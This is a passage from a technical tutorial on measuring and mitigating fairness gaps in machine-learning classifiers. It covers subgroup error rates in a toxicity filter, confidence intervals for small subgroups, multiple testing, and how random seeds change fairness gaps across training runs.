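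A developer can build these judgements into the acceptance rule. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rates that every subgroup must reach. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule with a minimum can still permit levelling down if it only requires the same share of each subgroup to be above that minimum. Even a minimum that every subgroup must reach can let one subgroup's rate fall. In the running example, a minimum true positive rate of 70% would let B fall from 80% to 70%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents this by giving each subgroup its own baseline. If B's baseline is its current 80%, the rule rejects any model that lowers B's rate.

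Insisting on this usually causes more false alarms. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (2025) recommends adjusting a model in favour of an underdiagnosed subgroup when the follow-up is low-risk and the benefit is large, preferably with a clinician checking the referrals. A wrongly deleted comment gets no such follow-up unless the platform allows appeals.

### The table to inspect

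Before accepting a smaller gap, the developer should compare the error counts for every cell. The next table lists these counts for the running example. The "weighted" column is hypothetical, and the last column uses the earlier calculation in which lowering A's threshold to 0.35 closed the gap.

| Errors on the test set | Out of | Unweighted | Weighted | Lower threshold in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
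| Toxic comments missed, A | 60 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Toxic comments missed, B | 180 | 36 | 45 | 36 |
| Harmless comments flagged, A | 140 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| Harmless comments flagged, B | 1,620 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| All errors | 2,000 | 81 | 84 | 83 |
| Gap in false negative rate | | 10 points | 0 | 0 |

Weighted training closes the gap and lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points, but the filter finds three more toxic comments in A and misses nine more in B. The loss share is 50%, an even split in percentage points, but the counts are uneven because B has three times as many toxic comments.

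The last column shows that B's loss wasn't necessary. The lower threshold has a downside too, but it falls within A, on people who post harmless comments about religion. A developer who thinks wrongly deleting a believer's post is as bad as leaving an insult up might reasonably keep the unweighted model despite its gap.

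## Measuring a gap when a subgroup has few test examples

In the running example, the 10-point gap in true positive rates depends on 60 toxic test comments in subgroup A. If a new model caught two more of them than the unweighted model does, A's rate would rise from 70% to 73.3% and the gap would shrink by a third, to 6.7 points. But the number a model catches could easily change by two on a different random sample of 60. Differences between training runs add further variation on top of this evaluation noise.

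### The standard error of a gap

Suppose the model catches each toxic comment in A with the same probability p. Every test comment is then like the toss of a biased coin. One toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and the share of successes in n tosses has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two subgroups contain different comments, so their variances add up, and the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

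With rates of 70% on 60 comments and 80% on 180, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0035 + 0.0009) = 0.066, or 6.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, to each side of the −10-point gap. It therefore runs from −23 to +3 points, where a negative gap means the model is worse on A.

Subgroup A contributes 80% of the variance. Even with unlimited toxic comments from B, the standard error would be 5.9 points. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 405 toxic comments from A and three times as many from B. At the current proportions, the test set would need about 13,500 comments instead of 2,000.

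If the true gap is 10 points, a test set of the current size will show a statistically significant gap only about a third of the time. Any significant estimate will also exaggerate the gap, because an estimate has to reach about 13 points to be significant.

### Comparing two models on the same comments

The developer usually wants to know whether the weighted model catches more toxic comments in A than the unweighted one. If each model had its own test set, the number of toxic comments needed for each would be

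n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both rates are near 70% and differ by 5 points, n is 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,300.

There is no need for separate test sets, though. The developer can run both models on the same comments and score each comment +1 if only the weighted model catches it, −1 if only the unweighted model does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the change in the true positive rate. If the models disagree on a share D of the comments, the variance of one score is D − Δ², so

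n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − Δ²) / Δ²

With D = 10%, a 5-point change requires only about 306 toxic comments.

The paired comparison is more precise because comments that both models catch, or both miss, add almost no noise. Two models with rates of 70% and unrelated errors would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the comments, which equals the bracket in the first formula. Pairing therefore helps more when the models share more of their mistakes. Two versions of one pretrained model will probably disagree much less often than that, and the developer can count the disagreements.

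Sampling only comments that mention a religion further reduces the number needed for the test. About 1,020 of these comments, chosen at random, would contain 306 toxic ones, whereas it would take 10,200 comments drawn from the whole dataset to find as many. The developer has to choose the sample without looking at either model's decisions, because a sample of flagged comments would leave out the toxic comments that the models missed.

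An exact calculation is better than the formula when the models disagree on very few comments. McNemar's test ignores the comments on which they agree and treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. If the weighted model catches two comments that the unweighted one misses, and misses none that the unweighted one catches, the p-value is 0.5, since two fair tosses match half the time. If the models disagree on six of the 60 comments, the result is significant only if all six favour the same model (p = 0.03), since a split of five to one gives p = 0.22. So A's rate would have to rise from 70% to at least 80% for this test set to show a significant improvement.

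A change in the gap also includes noise from B. If the models disagree on 10% of the toxic comments in each subgroup, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 9.4 if the models are scored on separate test sets. The hypothetical weighted model in the previous section closed the 10-point gap, a change of 2.1 standard errors. B's 5-point loss is also about 2.1 times its own standard error. A's 5-point gain is 1.2 times its own, because A has a third as many toxic comments, so the developer would have better evidence of harm to B than of any benefit to A.

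In the reward-model experiments by Zhao, Ni and colleagues, reweighting raised minority accuracy by 3 points on 300 test pairs. If the models trained with and without weights gave different answers on 10% of those pairs, the gain was about 1.6 standard errors.

### Intervals for very small subgroups

The standard-error formula uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true one and assumes the estimates follow a bell curve. Both are reasonable for 60 comments and a rate of 70%, but not for five comments or a rate near 100%.

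Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the gap on the new set, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, they use the same resampled comments for both. If the test set has many comments from the same people, it is better to draw all of a person's comments together, because one person's comments tend to resemble each other.

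The bootstrap needs no formula for the metric, but it can only draw on outcomes already in the sample. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of adjusting the output of a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. The test data had 42,138 students, of whom 42 were in an "unknown gender" category that combined non-binary students with those whose gender the college hadn't recorded. The reported rates imply that 18 of the 42 were successful.

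Before any adjustment, the model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 students who succeeded (66.7%), with a bootstrap interval from 43% to 88%. Three of the adjustments raised this to 72.2%, which is one more student. A fourth predicted success for all 18. Its bootstrap interval was 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty, because every resample of 18 correct predictions contains only correct predictions. An exact binomial interval would run from about 81% to 100%. The fourth adjustment also wrongly predicted success for two-thirds of the students who didn't succeed.

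Small samples can still reveal very large gaps. The unadjusted rates were 96.6% for women and 93.1% for men, both well above the interval for the 18 students.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of interval on census data in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Their classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the positive-prediction rates of a subgroup and everyone else.

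| People in the subgroup | Formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

In the first row, both the formula and the bootstrap give a narrower interval for two people than for 1,522, which makes no sense. The classifier predicted a low income for both people, so p(1 − p) is zero and the interval reflects only noise from the rest of the population.

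The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the rates might be before anyone sees the data. Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior, which has the same effect as adding one positive and one negative prediction to each side of the comparison. They draw many pairs of rates from the updated distribution, compute the gap for each pair, and take the middle 95%. For two people, the interval is very wide, as it should be, because so few people provide almost no information about the gap.

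The procedure counts positive and negative predictions in the subgroup and in the rest of the population. If all four counts meet a cut-off of 30, it uses the formula; otherwise it uses the Bayesian interval. It reports a gap if the interval excludes zero. On the census data, across all subgroups and 20 random splits, it found 1,159 gaps with a cut-off of 1 and about 1,097 with every cut-off from 20 upwards. The extra 60 or so were probably false alarms.

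The procedure also works for true positive rates, using caught and missed comments as the counts. The running example has only 18 missed comments in A, so the Bayesian interval applies. It runs from about −23.5 to +2 points, almost the same as the interval from the formula.

The prior can matter a lot in tiny subgroups. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with one based on the training data, the upper end of the interval for a subgroup of two people fell from +48.8 to +3.7 points. A developer who uses an informative prior should also report the result with a flat one.

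### How large a gap a small subgroup can reveal

Some subgroups are too small for a test to detect any gap. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many negative decisions a subgroup needs before their test finds a disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 30% of all applicants, a subgroup of ten needs at least six rejections. If it rejects half, the same subgroup needs nine rejections. If it rejects 90%, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, and at that size all of them must be rejected. At that rejection rate, all 35 would be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time.

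*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured detection rates with simulated data. A large reference group had a true positive rate of 85%, and the small subgroups had a planted rate of 70%, so the true gap was −0.15. For each size, the experiment tested about 60 subgroups over ten runs:

| Positive examples in the subgroup | Gap detected |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 52% |
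| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

The sizes count positive examples, not all members, so a subgroup with a 10% base rate would need about 1,200 members to reach the last row. The test used the model's predictions on its own training data, so results on new data could differ somewhat. Still, a 15-point gap is large, and the test found it only about half the time with 30 positive examples.

The same paper proposes a score called the *significant excess*, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The running example has a significant excess of zero. With ten times as many test comments and the same rates, the interval would run from −14.1 to −5.9 points, and the excess would be 5.9 points. The score is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict because it reflects the size of the gap, but a low score can mean either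 a small gap or a small sample.

A significance test doesn't measure whether a gap matters, so a developer needs the gap's size as well as its interval. In the census data, Ferrara and colleagues found a large subgroup with a statistically significant gap of less than 10 points, which a common rule of thumb would ignore. In data on criminal defendants, the same rule flagged one small subgroup in about half of the random splits, while the significance test gave the same answer in every split.

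### The worst of many noisy subgroups

The noise described so far goes in both directions, but a metric that picks out an extreme, such as worst-group accuracy or the largest gap between any two subgroups, also has a systematic error. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) measures how well the words a hate-speech classifier relies on match the words human annotators marked, and reports the largest difference between any two of eight target groups.

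Suppose that a model catches exactly 80% of the toxic comments in every subgroup, so there is no gap. Some subgroups will score above 80% and others below by luck, and the metric picks out the luckiest and the unluckiest. On average, a developer would see:

| Subgroups | Largest gap, 100 positives each | Lowest rate, 100 positives each | Largest gap, 1,000 positives each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 77.7% | 1.4 points |
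| 4 | 8.2 points | 75.9% | 2.6 points |
| 8 | 11.4 points | 74.3% | 3.6 points |
| 16 | 14.1 points | 72.9% | 4.5 points |

Taking the absolute value of a single gap has a similar effect. In another simulation from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, ten subgroups with no true gap still had an average absolute gap of 4.8 points on test data.

A bootstrap interval doesn't correct the upward bias in the largest gap between subgroups, because each resample adds more noise to the subgroup rates and tends to widen that gap further. Talukdar and colleagues report bootstrap intervals and note that small groups have noisier averages. Their evaluation set has 27,566 instances, so the bias is probably modest there, but it would be serious in a set of a few hundred comments.

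The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy can also hide some of the benefit of reweighting. Suppose an unweighted model is 70% accurate on one cell and 90% accurate on three others, a weighted model is 80% accurate on all four, and each cell has 100 test examples. Weighting raises true worst-group accuracy by 10 points. The unweighted model's weakest cell is far below the others, so its measured worst-group accuracy averages close to 70%. The weighted model's measured worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four noisy estimates of 80%, so it averages about 76%. The measured improvement therefore averages about 6 points instead of 10.

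The simplest correction is to find the worst cell on validation data and report that cell's accuracy on the test data. This removes the selection effect, but the chosen cell may not be the true worst, so the result is slightly too high on average, whereas the usual estimate is too low.

Another correction replaces the largest gap with the variance between subgroups and subtracts the part due to sampling noise. In 2022, Lum, Zhang and Bower showed that many common measures of disparity across groups are statistically biased, especially when some groups are small, and proposed a corrected variance of this kind. Suppose eight subgroups with 100 positives each have measured true positive rates of 72, 75, 77, 79, 81, 82, 86 and 88%. The variance of these rates is 29.1 squared points. The average sampling variance, p(1 − p)/(n − 1), is 15.9, more than half of the total. Subtracting it leaves 13.2,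 so the true rates probably have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the measured ones. If all eight subgroups had the same true rate, the largest gap would still be 16 points or more, as it is here, about one time in ten.

The same figures can improve the estimate for each subgroup. A pooled estimate moves each rate towards the overall average, and moves noisier rates further. The share of its own deviation that a subgroup keeps is

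true variance / (true variance + sampling variance) = 13.2 / (13.2 + 15.9) = 0.45

The lowest rate would then move from 72% to 76.4%, and the highest from 88% to 83.6%. The adjusted rates are better guesses for most subgroups, but the gap between the lowest and highest is now 7.3 points, which is probably too small. To estimate the largest gap, the developer should simulate many sets of plausible true rates and find the largest gap in each set.

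Pooling can also hide a real problem. A subgroup with ten positives would keep only about 8% of its deviation from the average. If the model caught five of the ten, the pooled estimate would be about 78%, close to the average, even though the observed rate is 50%. Pooling assumes that small subgroups resemble the others, but developers often measure them because they suspect they don't.

### Intersectional subgroups

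Subgroups shrink quickly when developers combine attributes. If A's 60 toxic comments split evenly across five religions and two sexes, each combination has six, so one comment moves its true positive rate by 16.7 points. If the true rate were 80% in all ten combinations, the model would still have a 65% chance of catching half or fewer of the comments in at least one.

Real benchmarks have just as few examples per subgroup. One experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* combined race, sex, age and country of birth in census data, which gave about 228 overlapping subgroups for 4,522 training examples, or fewer than five positive examples per subgroup.

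Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 20 tests on a fair model will find one gap on average. A developer can divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). For ten subgroups, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors and requires about 70% more positives for the same power. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. With this procedure, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* found an average of 0.3 significant gaps among 31 subgroups in a credit dataset with 500 test examples.

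Noise in small subgroups can mislead training too. The simulation compared two penalties on gaps in true positive rates. The first applied to every gap equally, and the second mostly to gaps with statistical support. In subgroups with five to eight positive examples, the results at similar overall loss were:

| Average absolute gap | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.5 points | 20.0 points |
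| Penalty on every gap | 9.5 points | 16.3 points |
| Penalty on supported gaps | 8.7 points | 12.9 points |

The first penalty halved the gap on the training data, but most of that improvement didn't carry over to the test data. The same risk applies to example weights when a developer sets a cell's weight from its error rate on six validation comments.

### When the test finds no gap

A gap may exist even if the test does not detect it. The interval for the running example includes zero but also a gap of 20 points, and the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 95% that the model does worse on A. This falls short of the usual standard, since a two-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly 97.5%. The developer may still reasonably act on this evidence, especially if the remedy requires few resources.

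To show that a gap is small, the developer needs a different test. The whole confidence interval must lie inside a range the developer chose in advance as tolerable, such as −5 to +5 points. With true positive rates of 80%, this would require at least 330 toxic comments in A and three times as many in B, even if the measured gap were zero.

Relying on significance alone also favours large subgroups. If two subgroups have the same 10-point gap, and one has 600 toxic test comments and the other 60, a significance test will nearly always detect the first gap and usually miss the second. A developer who fixes only significant gaps would then leave the smaller subgroup with a worse model because it has fewer test examples. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges this problem in its own training method, which doesn't correct gaps that lack statistical support. It recommends treating such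 a gap as unresolved and reporting the raw gap, the interval, the counts and the smallest gap the test could have detected. A looser significance level protects small subgroups better but somewhat lowers overall performance.

The developer can also collect more comments from the subgroup, or merge it with a similar subgroup if the two plausibly share a cause of error. For the smallest subgroups, details of how the model was built, such as which kinds of insult are missing from its training data, may be better evidence than test results.

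## Separating the effect of weights from run-to-run variation

The previous section treated the weighted and unweighted models as fixed. Retraining either one with a new random seed would lead to somewhat different mistakes, and the gap between subgroups could widen or close with no change to the data weights. So when the gap shrinks after one weighted run, the cause could be the data weights or the seed.

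### How equally accurate models get different gaps

In the running example, the unweighted model makes 81 errors on the 2,000 test comments, including 18 missed toxic comments in subgroup A. Suppose a second run misses only 12 of these but wrongly flags six more harmless comments in B. It also makes 81 errors, so both runs have an accuracy of 95.95%. But the gap in true positive rates falls from 10 points to zero, while B's false positive rate rises by less than 0.4 points.

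D'Amour and colleagues call it underspecification when many different models satisfy the training objective equally well. The 8,100 harmless training comments in B constrain the model's behaviour on similar comments fairly tightly, but the 300 toxic comments in A constrain its behaviour on comments like them much less.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the random seed on toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned more than a dozen pretrained language models on two datasets and compared texts that mention religion, race or gender with texts that don't. Their metric was the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. On HateXplain, a small set of social media posts, DeBERTa-large had a balanced accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80 whatever the seed, but its gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, so it was one of the best models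 in the comparison with some seeds and one of the worst with others. On Jigsaw, a much larger set of comments on news articles, the gap varied by at most about 0.05.

### Where the randomness comes from

A fine-tuning run starts from random values in the new last layer, shuffles the training data before each epoch, and often switches off random units (dropout). Upsampling and subsetting also randomly select the examples the model sees. Processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

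The last source matters even when a developer fixes every seed. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained each image classifier 16 times with the same seed, data, software and hardware. The demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% in the most extreme case and varied by less than 0.1 points in others. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not eliminate the variation. A fixed seed is still useful for debugging, but a single run with it shows only one of the gaps that training could produce.

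Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effects of initial weights and data order. They trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000, and measured the gap between women and men in absolute average odds. They did 50 runs with the same data order and different initial weights, and 50 with the same initial weights and different orders. From epoch 100 to epoch 300, the gap rose and fell almost in step across runs that shared a data order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 across runs that shared initial weights.

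The same pattern held on two other tasks, under both demographic parity and equal opportunity, and with other batch sizes and learning rates. Dropout weakened it somewhat.

Data order matters so much because the latest batches strongly influence the gap. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints with different training histories and continued training them all on the same sequence of batches. The differences in their gaps shrank well within a single epoch. Smaller cells were more volatile. The smallest cell, women with high incomes, had almost twice the share of people whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100.

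Some variation arises before fine-tuning begins. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters, that differed only in their pretraining seed. It measured how often each version preferred a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. On CrowS-Pairs, one of the paper's two benchmarks, the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points and a range of 3.94 points. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance had a range of 19.44 points. Sampling noise probably explains part of this wider range, since some categories have fewer than 100 examples.

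Fine-tuning doesn't remove the differences between pretraining seeds. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), researchers pretrained BERT with many seeds and fine-tuned five models from each pretrained model to identify whom a pronoun refers to. They scored how closely the models' choices followed occupational gender patterns, then averaged the scores for each pretraining seed. These averages were 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the spread would have been ± 0.05, so the seed accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance between the averages.

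Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 7 and 11 billion parameters using LoRA. They found that the models' cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. These biases are not gaps between subgroups, but the finding suggests that data weights may also work differently for different pretrained models. A developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model with ten seeds learns only how well the weights work for that model.

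### Six seeds of a speech model

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement of seed effects, in speech recognition. The researchers adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of recorded English. They trained LoRA matrices and the module that converts audio into tokens, starting both from the released versions, so the seed did not affect their initial values. They used six seeds and five levels of audio compression, which controls how many tokens represent each second of speech. They did not test example weights, so their results show how large seed effects can be but not whether weights help.

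Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. For Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, error rates across the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. A bootstrap interval from one run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

This comparison understates the difference because a 95% interval covers 3.92 standard errors, whereas six random draws span only about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The standard deviation across seeds is about 1.85 points, about four times the test sample's standard error of 0.45 points.

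Validation on held-out recordings similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the six runs differed there by 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best validation result did worst.

Ginjala and colleagues compared the effects of seed and compression by training one model for every combination of three seeds and three compression levels. Most of the gaps they report are the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate.

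| Gap between speakers by | Variation due to compression | Variation due to seed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 8.3% | 85.3% |
| Accent | 1.1% | 91.0% |
| Gender | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| Age | 90.8% | 4.9% |

The researchers chose ethnicity as the main comparison using a rule they set before seeing any results. But the rule kept the comparison only if the standard deviation due to the seed was at least 1.5 times that due to compression, which partly explains the seed's large share of the variation. The gender and age results show that a design choice can matter far more than the seed.

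More data reduced the seed's effect without removing it. With 960 hours of speech from a more varied set of recordings, the seed changed the metrics more than compression did in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. However, the seed's effect grew between 100 and 460 hours. Training for three epochs instead of one made the spread for ethnicity 1.2 times as large. Switching off dropout left 78% of the spread, which suggests that data order was the main source, although the researchers didn't control for hardware effects.

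### What a larger test set can fix

Ginjala and colleagues also enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best accent groups became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. A larger test set measures each trained model more precisely, but it does not reduce the real differences between models trained with different seeds.

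In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained classifiers on the notes of intensive-care patients using 1,000 pairs of seeds, one for initial values and one for data order. Runs with nearly the same overall performance had very different subgroup gaps. Much of this variation came from small test samples. The test set for predicting deaths in hospital had 1,860 White, 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian patients. When the researchers cut every subgroup's test sample to the size of the smallest, results for the large subgroups varied about as much as results for the small ones.

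Both findings make sense, because seeds affect a measured rate in two ways. A seed can change how well the model handles the subgroup in general, which a larger test set won't remove. It can also change which individual comments the model catches, and this averages out over a large enough sample. Suppose two runs of the same recipe would catch the same share of toxic comments in the long run but disagree on a share D of them. On n test comments, each run's rate then has a standard deviation of

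√(D / 2n)

With D = 10%, this is 2.9 points for the 60 toxic comments in A and 1.7 for the 180 in B. The gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, even though the models are equally good. Ten times as many test comments would reduce the standard deviation to about 1 point.

### Mitigation over several seeds

Few studies of reweighting report enough runs to separate its effect from variation caused by the random seed. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from leading conferences between 2016 and 2020, and only 11 repeated training runs with the same settings.

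The most direct test on pretrained models is by Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice of Equity*. They fine-tuned two speech models to tell healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, using recordings of about 30 seconds. One model, SpeechCARE, combines a speech network with a text network. The other adapts Whisper, a transcription model, with LoRA. They trained each model using five seeds, both with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights. The table shows true positive rates averaged equally over the three diagnoses.

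| | SpeechCARE, unweighted | Weighted | Whisper, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 46.2% | 59.4% | about 46% | 55.1% |
| Women | 57.7% | 72.0% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| Men | 57.2% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 62.3% |

The gains for people over 80 are large, and with five runs, they are unlikely to come from one lucky seed. But Haghbin and colleagues also describe the results for women and men as an improvement in equality of opportunity, which is hard to accept. Both sexes gained, but the gap between them grew from 0.5 to 9.9 points in one model and from 0.2 to 4.8 in the other.

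The intervals in this study cover only variation between seeds. All the runs share a test set of 412 people, and some combinations of age group and diagnosis contain very few of them. The published detection rates for mild impairment in people over 80 are all multiples of 1/90, which is what five runs on 18 people would produce. The subgroup's overall rate gives three diagnoses equal weight, so each of these 18 people accounts for 1.9 percentage points of it. Training with 50 more seeds would not show whether the gain carries over to other patients.

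Other studies tested mitigation without weights. Baldini and colleagues adjusted the outputs of trained models, which reduced BERT's gap for religion on Jigsaw from 0.18 to 0.08. Comparing two versions of the same trained model avoids the seed problem to some extent. Retraining with weights produces a new model, so the measured change combines the effects of the weights and the seed. According to Ganesh and colleagues, *The MultiBERTs* applied common mitigation methods to models pretrained with different seeds, and the results varied so much that the researchers questioned the methods' value.

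In 14 of 154 comparisons by Qian and colleagues, a mitigation method that increased bias on average could have appeared to reduce it in a single pair of runs. One such method, which trains a network to hide the protected attribute, increased a measure of bias from 7.4% to 8.7% on average over 16 runs. Someone who trained each model only once could have seen a drop from 7.8% to 6.1%.

### Whether weights add variation of their own

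Weights are likely to make the gap less stable. If the last few batches have a large influence, the gap's stability depends on how much the weight of a small cell varies from batch to batch. In batches of 32 from the running example, balancing the cells gives the toxic comments in A an average total weight of 8 per batch, whether through the loss or the sampler. The standard deviation is about 8 with loss weights but only 2.4 with a sampler. Upsampling should therefore depend less on data order than upweighting, although none of the studies here tests this.

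Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap between subgroups still varied widely between runs when they used a loss that penalises unequal error rates, Kamiran and Calders's weights, or FairBatch, which adjusts the mixture of subgroups in each batch. The F1 score, an overall measure of performance, varied much less. These methods didn't remove run-to-run variation, but that doesn't mean they added any.

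Qian and colleagues tested this more directly with 22 mitigation methods, seven of which rebalanced the training data. Across all methods, bias fell in 103 of 154 comparisons, and its variance rose significantly in 36 of those 103. A later poster by Qian (2022) reports increases in variance in 53 of all 154 comparisons.

However, the researchers first normalised each method's results to remove the effect of the average, which appears to mean that they measured variation relative to the size of the gap. If a method halves the gap but its standard deviation stays at 2 points, its relative variation doubles. The 36 cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for a developer who wants to know how many points the gap will move.

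Weights reduce the effective sample size, so the model depends more on which rare examples happen to be in the training data. Repeating training with different seeds doesn't measure this dependence, because every run uses the same data. The clearest case is last-layer retraining by penalised logistic regression. The optimiser reaches the same solution from any starting point, so the seed makes no difference unless the method also draws a random subset.

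To measure this instability, a developer can repeatedly resample the training data and refit the model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this about 100 times per setting on standard fairness datasets in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. For each person in the test set, they calculated the probability that two of the models agree. With random forests on the COMPAS reoffending dataset, this probability was below 0.7 for about half of the people, so roughly 18 or more of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models split almost evenly.

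Cooper and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they tested were close to fair before any mitigation, once they accounted for run-to-run variation. A developer who retrains only the last layer could easily compare weighted and unweighted training in the same way.

### A seed budget

Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of σ across seeds. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than

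1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

only 5% of the time. If σ is 2 points, a weighted and an unweighted run have to differ by about 5.5 points before the developer can rule out the seed as the explanation. Ginjala and colleagues apply the same rule to their speech model.

A single pair of runs can't reliably detect smaller effects. If weighting shrinks the gap by 3 points and σ is 2 points, comparing one weighted run with one unweighted run will show a significant difference less than a fifth of the time. About one time in seven, the weighted run will have the larger gap.

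For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the developer needs this many runs per arm, meaning that many with weights and that many without:

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

For σ = 2 and Δ = 3, this gives 7 runs per arm, or 14 in total. The next table gives other cases, rounded up.

| Standard deviation across seeds | Difference needed between single runs | Runs per arm to detect 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
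|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.8 points | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 5.5 points | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 points | 8.3 points | 36 | 16 | 6 |

The smallest numbers are too low because they assume the developer already knows σ. With a t-test, which accounts for estimating σ from the same runs, the 7 becomes 8 or 9.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If six runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.9 points, and the number of runs needed to detect a 3-point effect anywhere from 3 to 42. Ginjala and colleagues warn that their own figures, also from six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They also found that the number of runs needed changed by more than a factor of two between 460 and 960 hours of data, so σ from someone else's experiment may not apply.

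In the running example, σ would probably be larger than 2. If two runs of the same recipe classify 10% of toxic comments differently, the small test set alone produces a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and detecting a 3-point effect would take 20 runs per arm. Collecting more toxic comments from A might well be cheaper than that many runs. Five runs per arm would usually be enough to detect the 13-point gain that Haghbin and colleagues found for people over 80, unless σ was above about 7 points.

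Adding runs doesn't reduce the noise from a small test set. To account for variation in both the runs and the test comments, the developer can record which runs catch each comment, then repeatedly resample the runs and comments together and recompute the change in the gap each time. *The MultiBERTs* uses a method like this, called the multi-bootstrap. Resampling only the comments gives an interval that applies only to the models the developer trained, while resampling only the runs gives one that applies only to the comments in the test set.

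### Matched seeds

The developer can often save runs by training the weighted and unweighted models in pairs that share a seed. If the gaps of the two models in a pair have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is (1 − ρ) times the number of runs per arm needed without pairing. With ρ = 0.5, the developer needs 4 pairs instead of 7 runs per arm.

Results from Ginjala and colleagues suggest that ρ, the correlation between runs that share a seed, can be high. They used the same seeds at every compression level, and the ethnicity gap depended mostly on the seed, with little interaction between seed and compression. Their percentages correspond to a ρ of about 0.9, although this comes from only three seeds. Reweighting might lower ρ more than compression does, because it changes how much each example contributes to each update.

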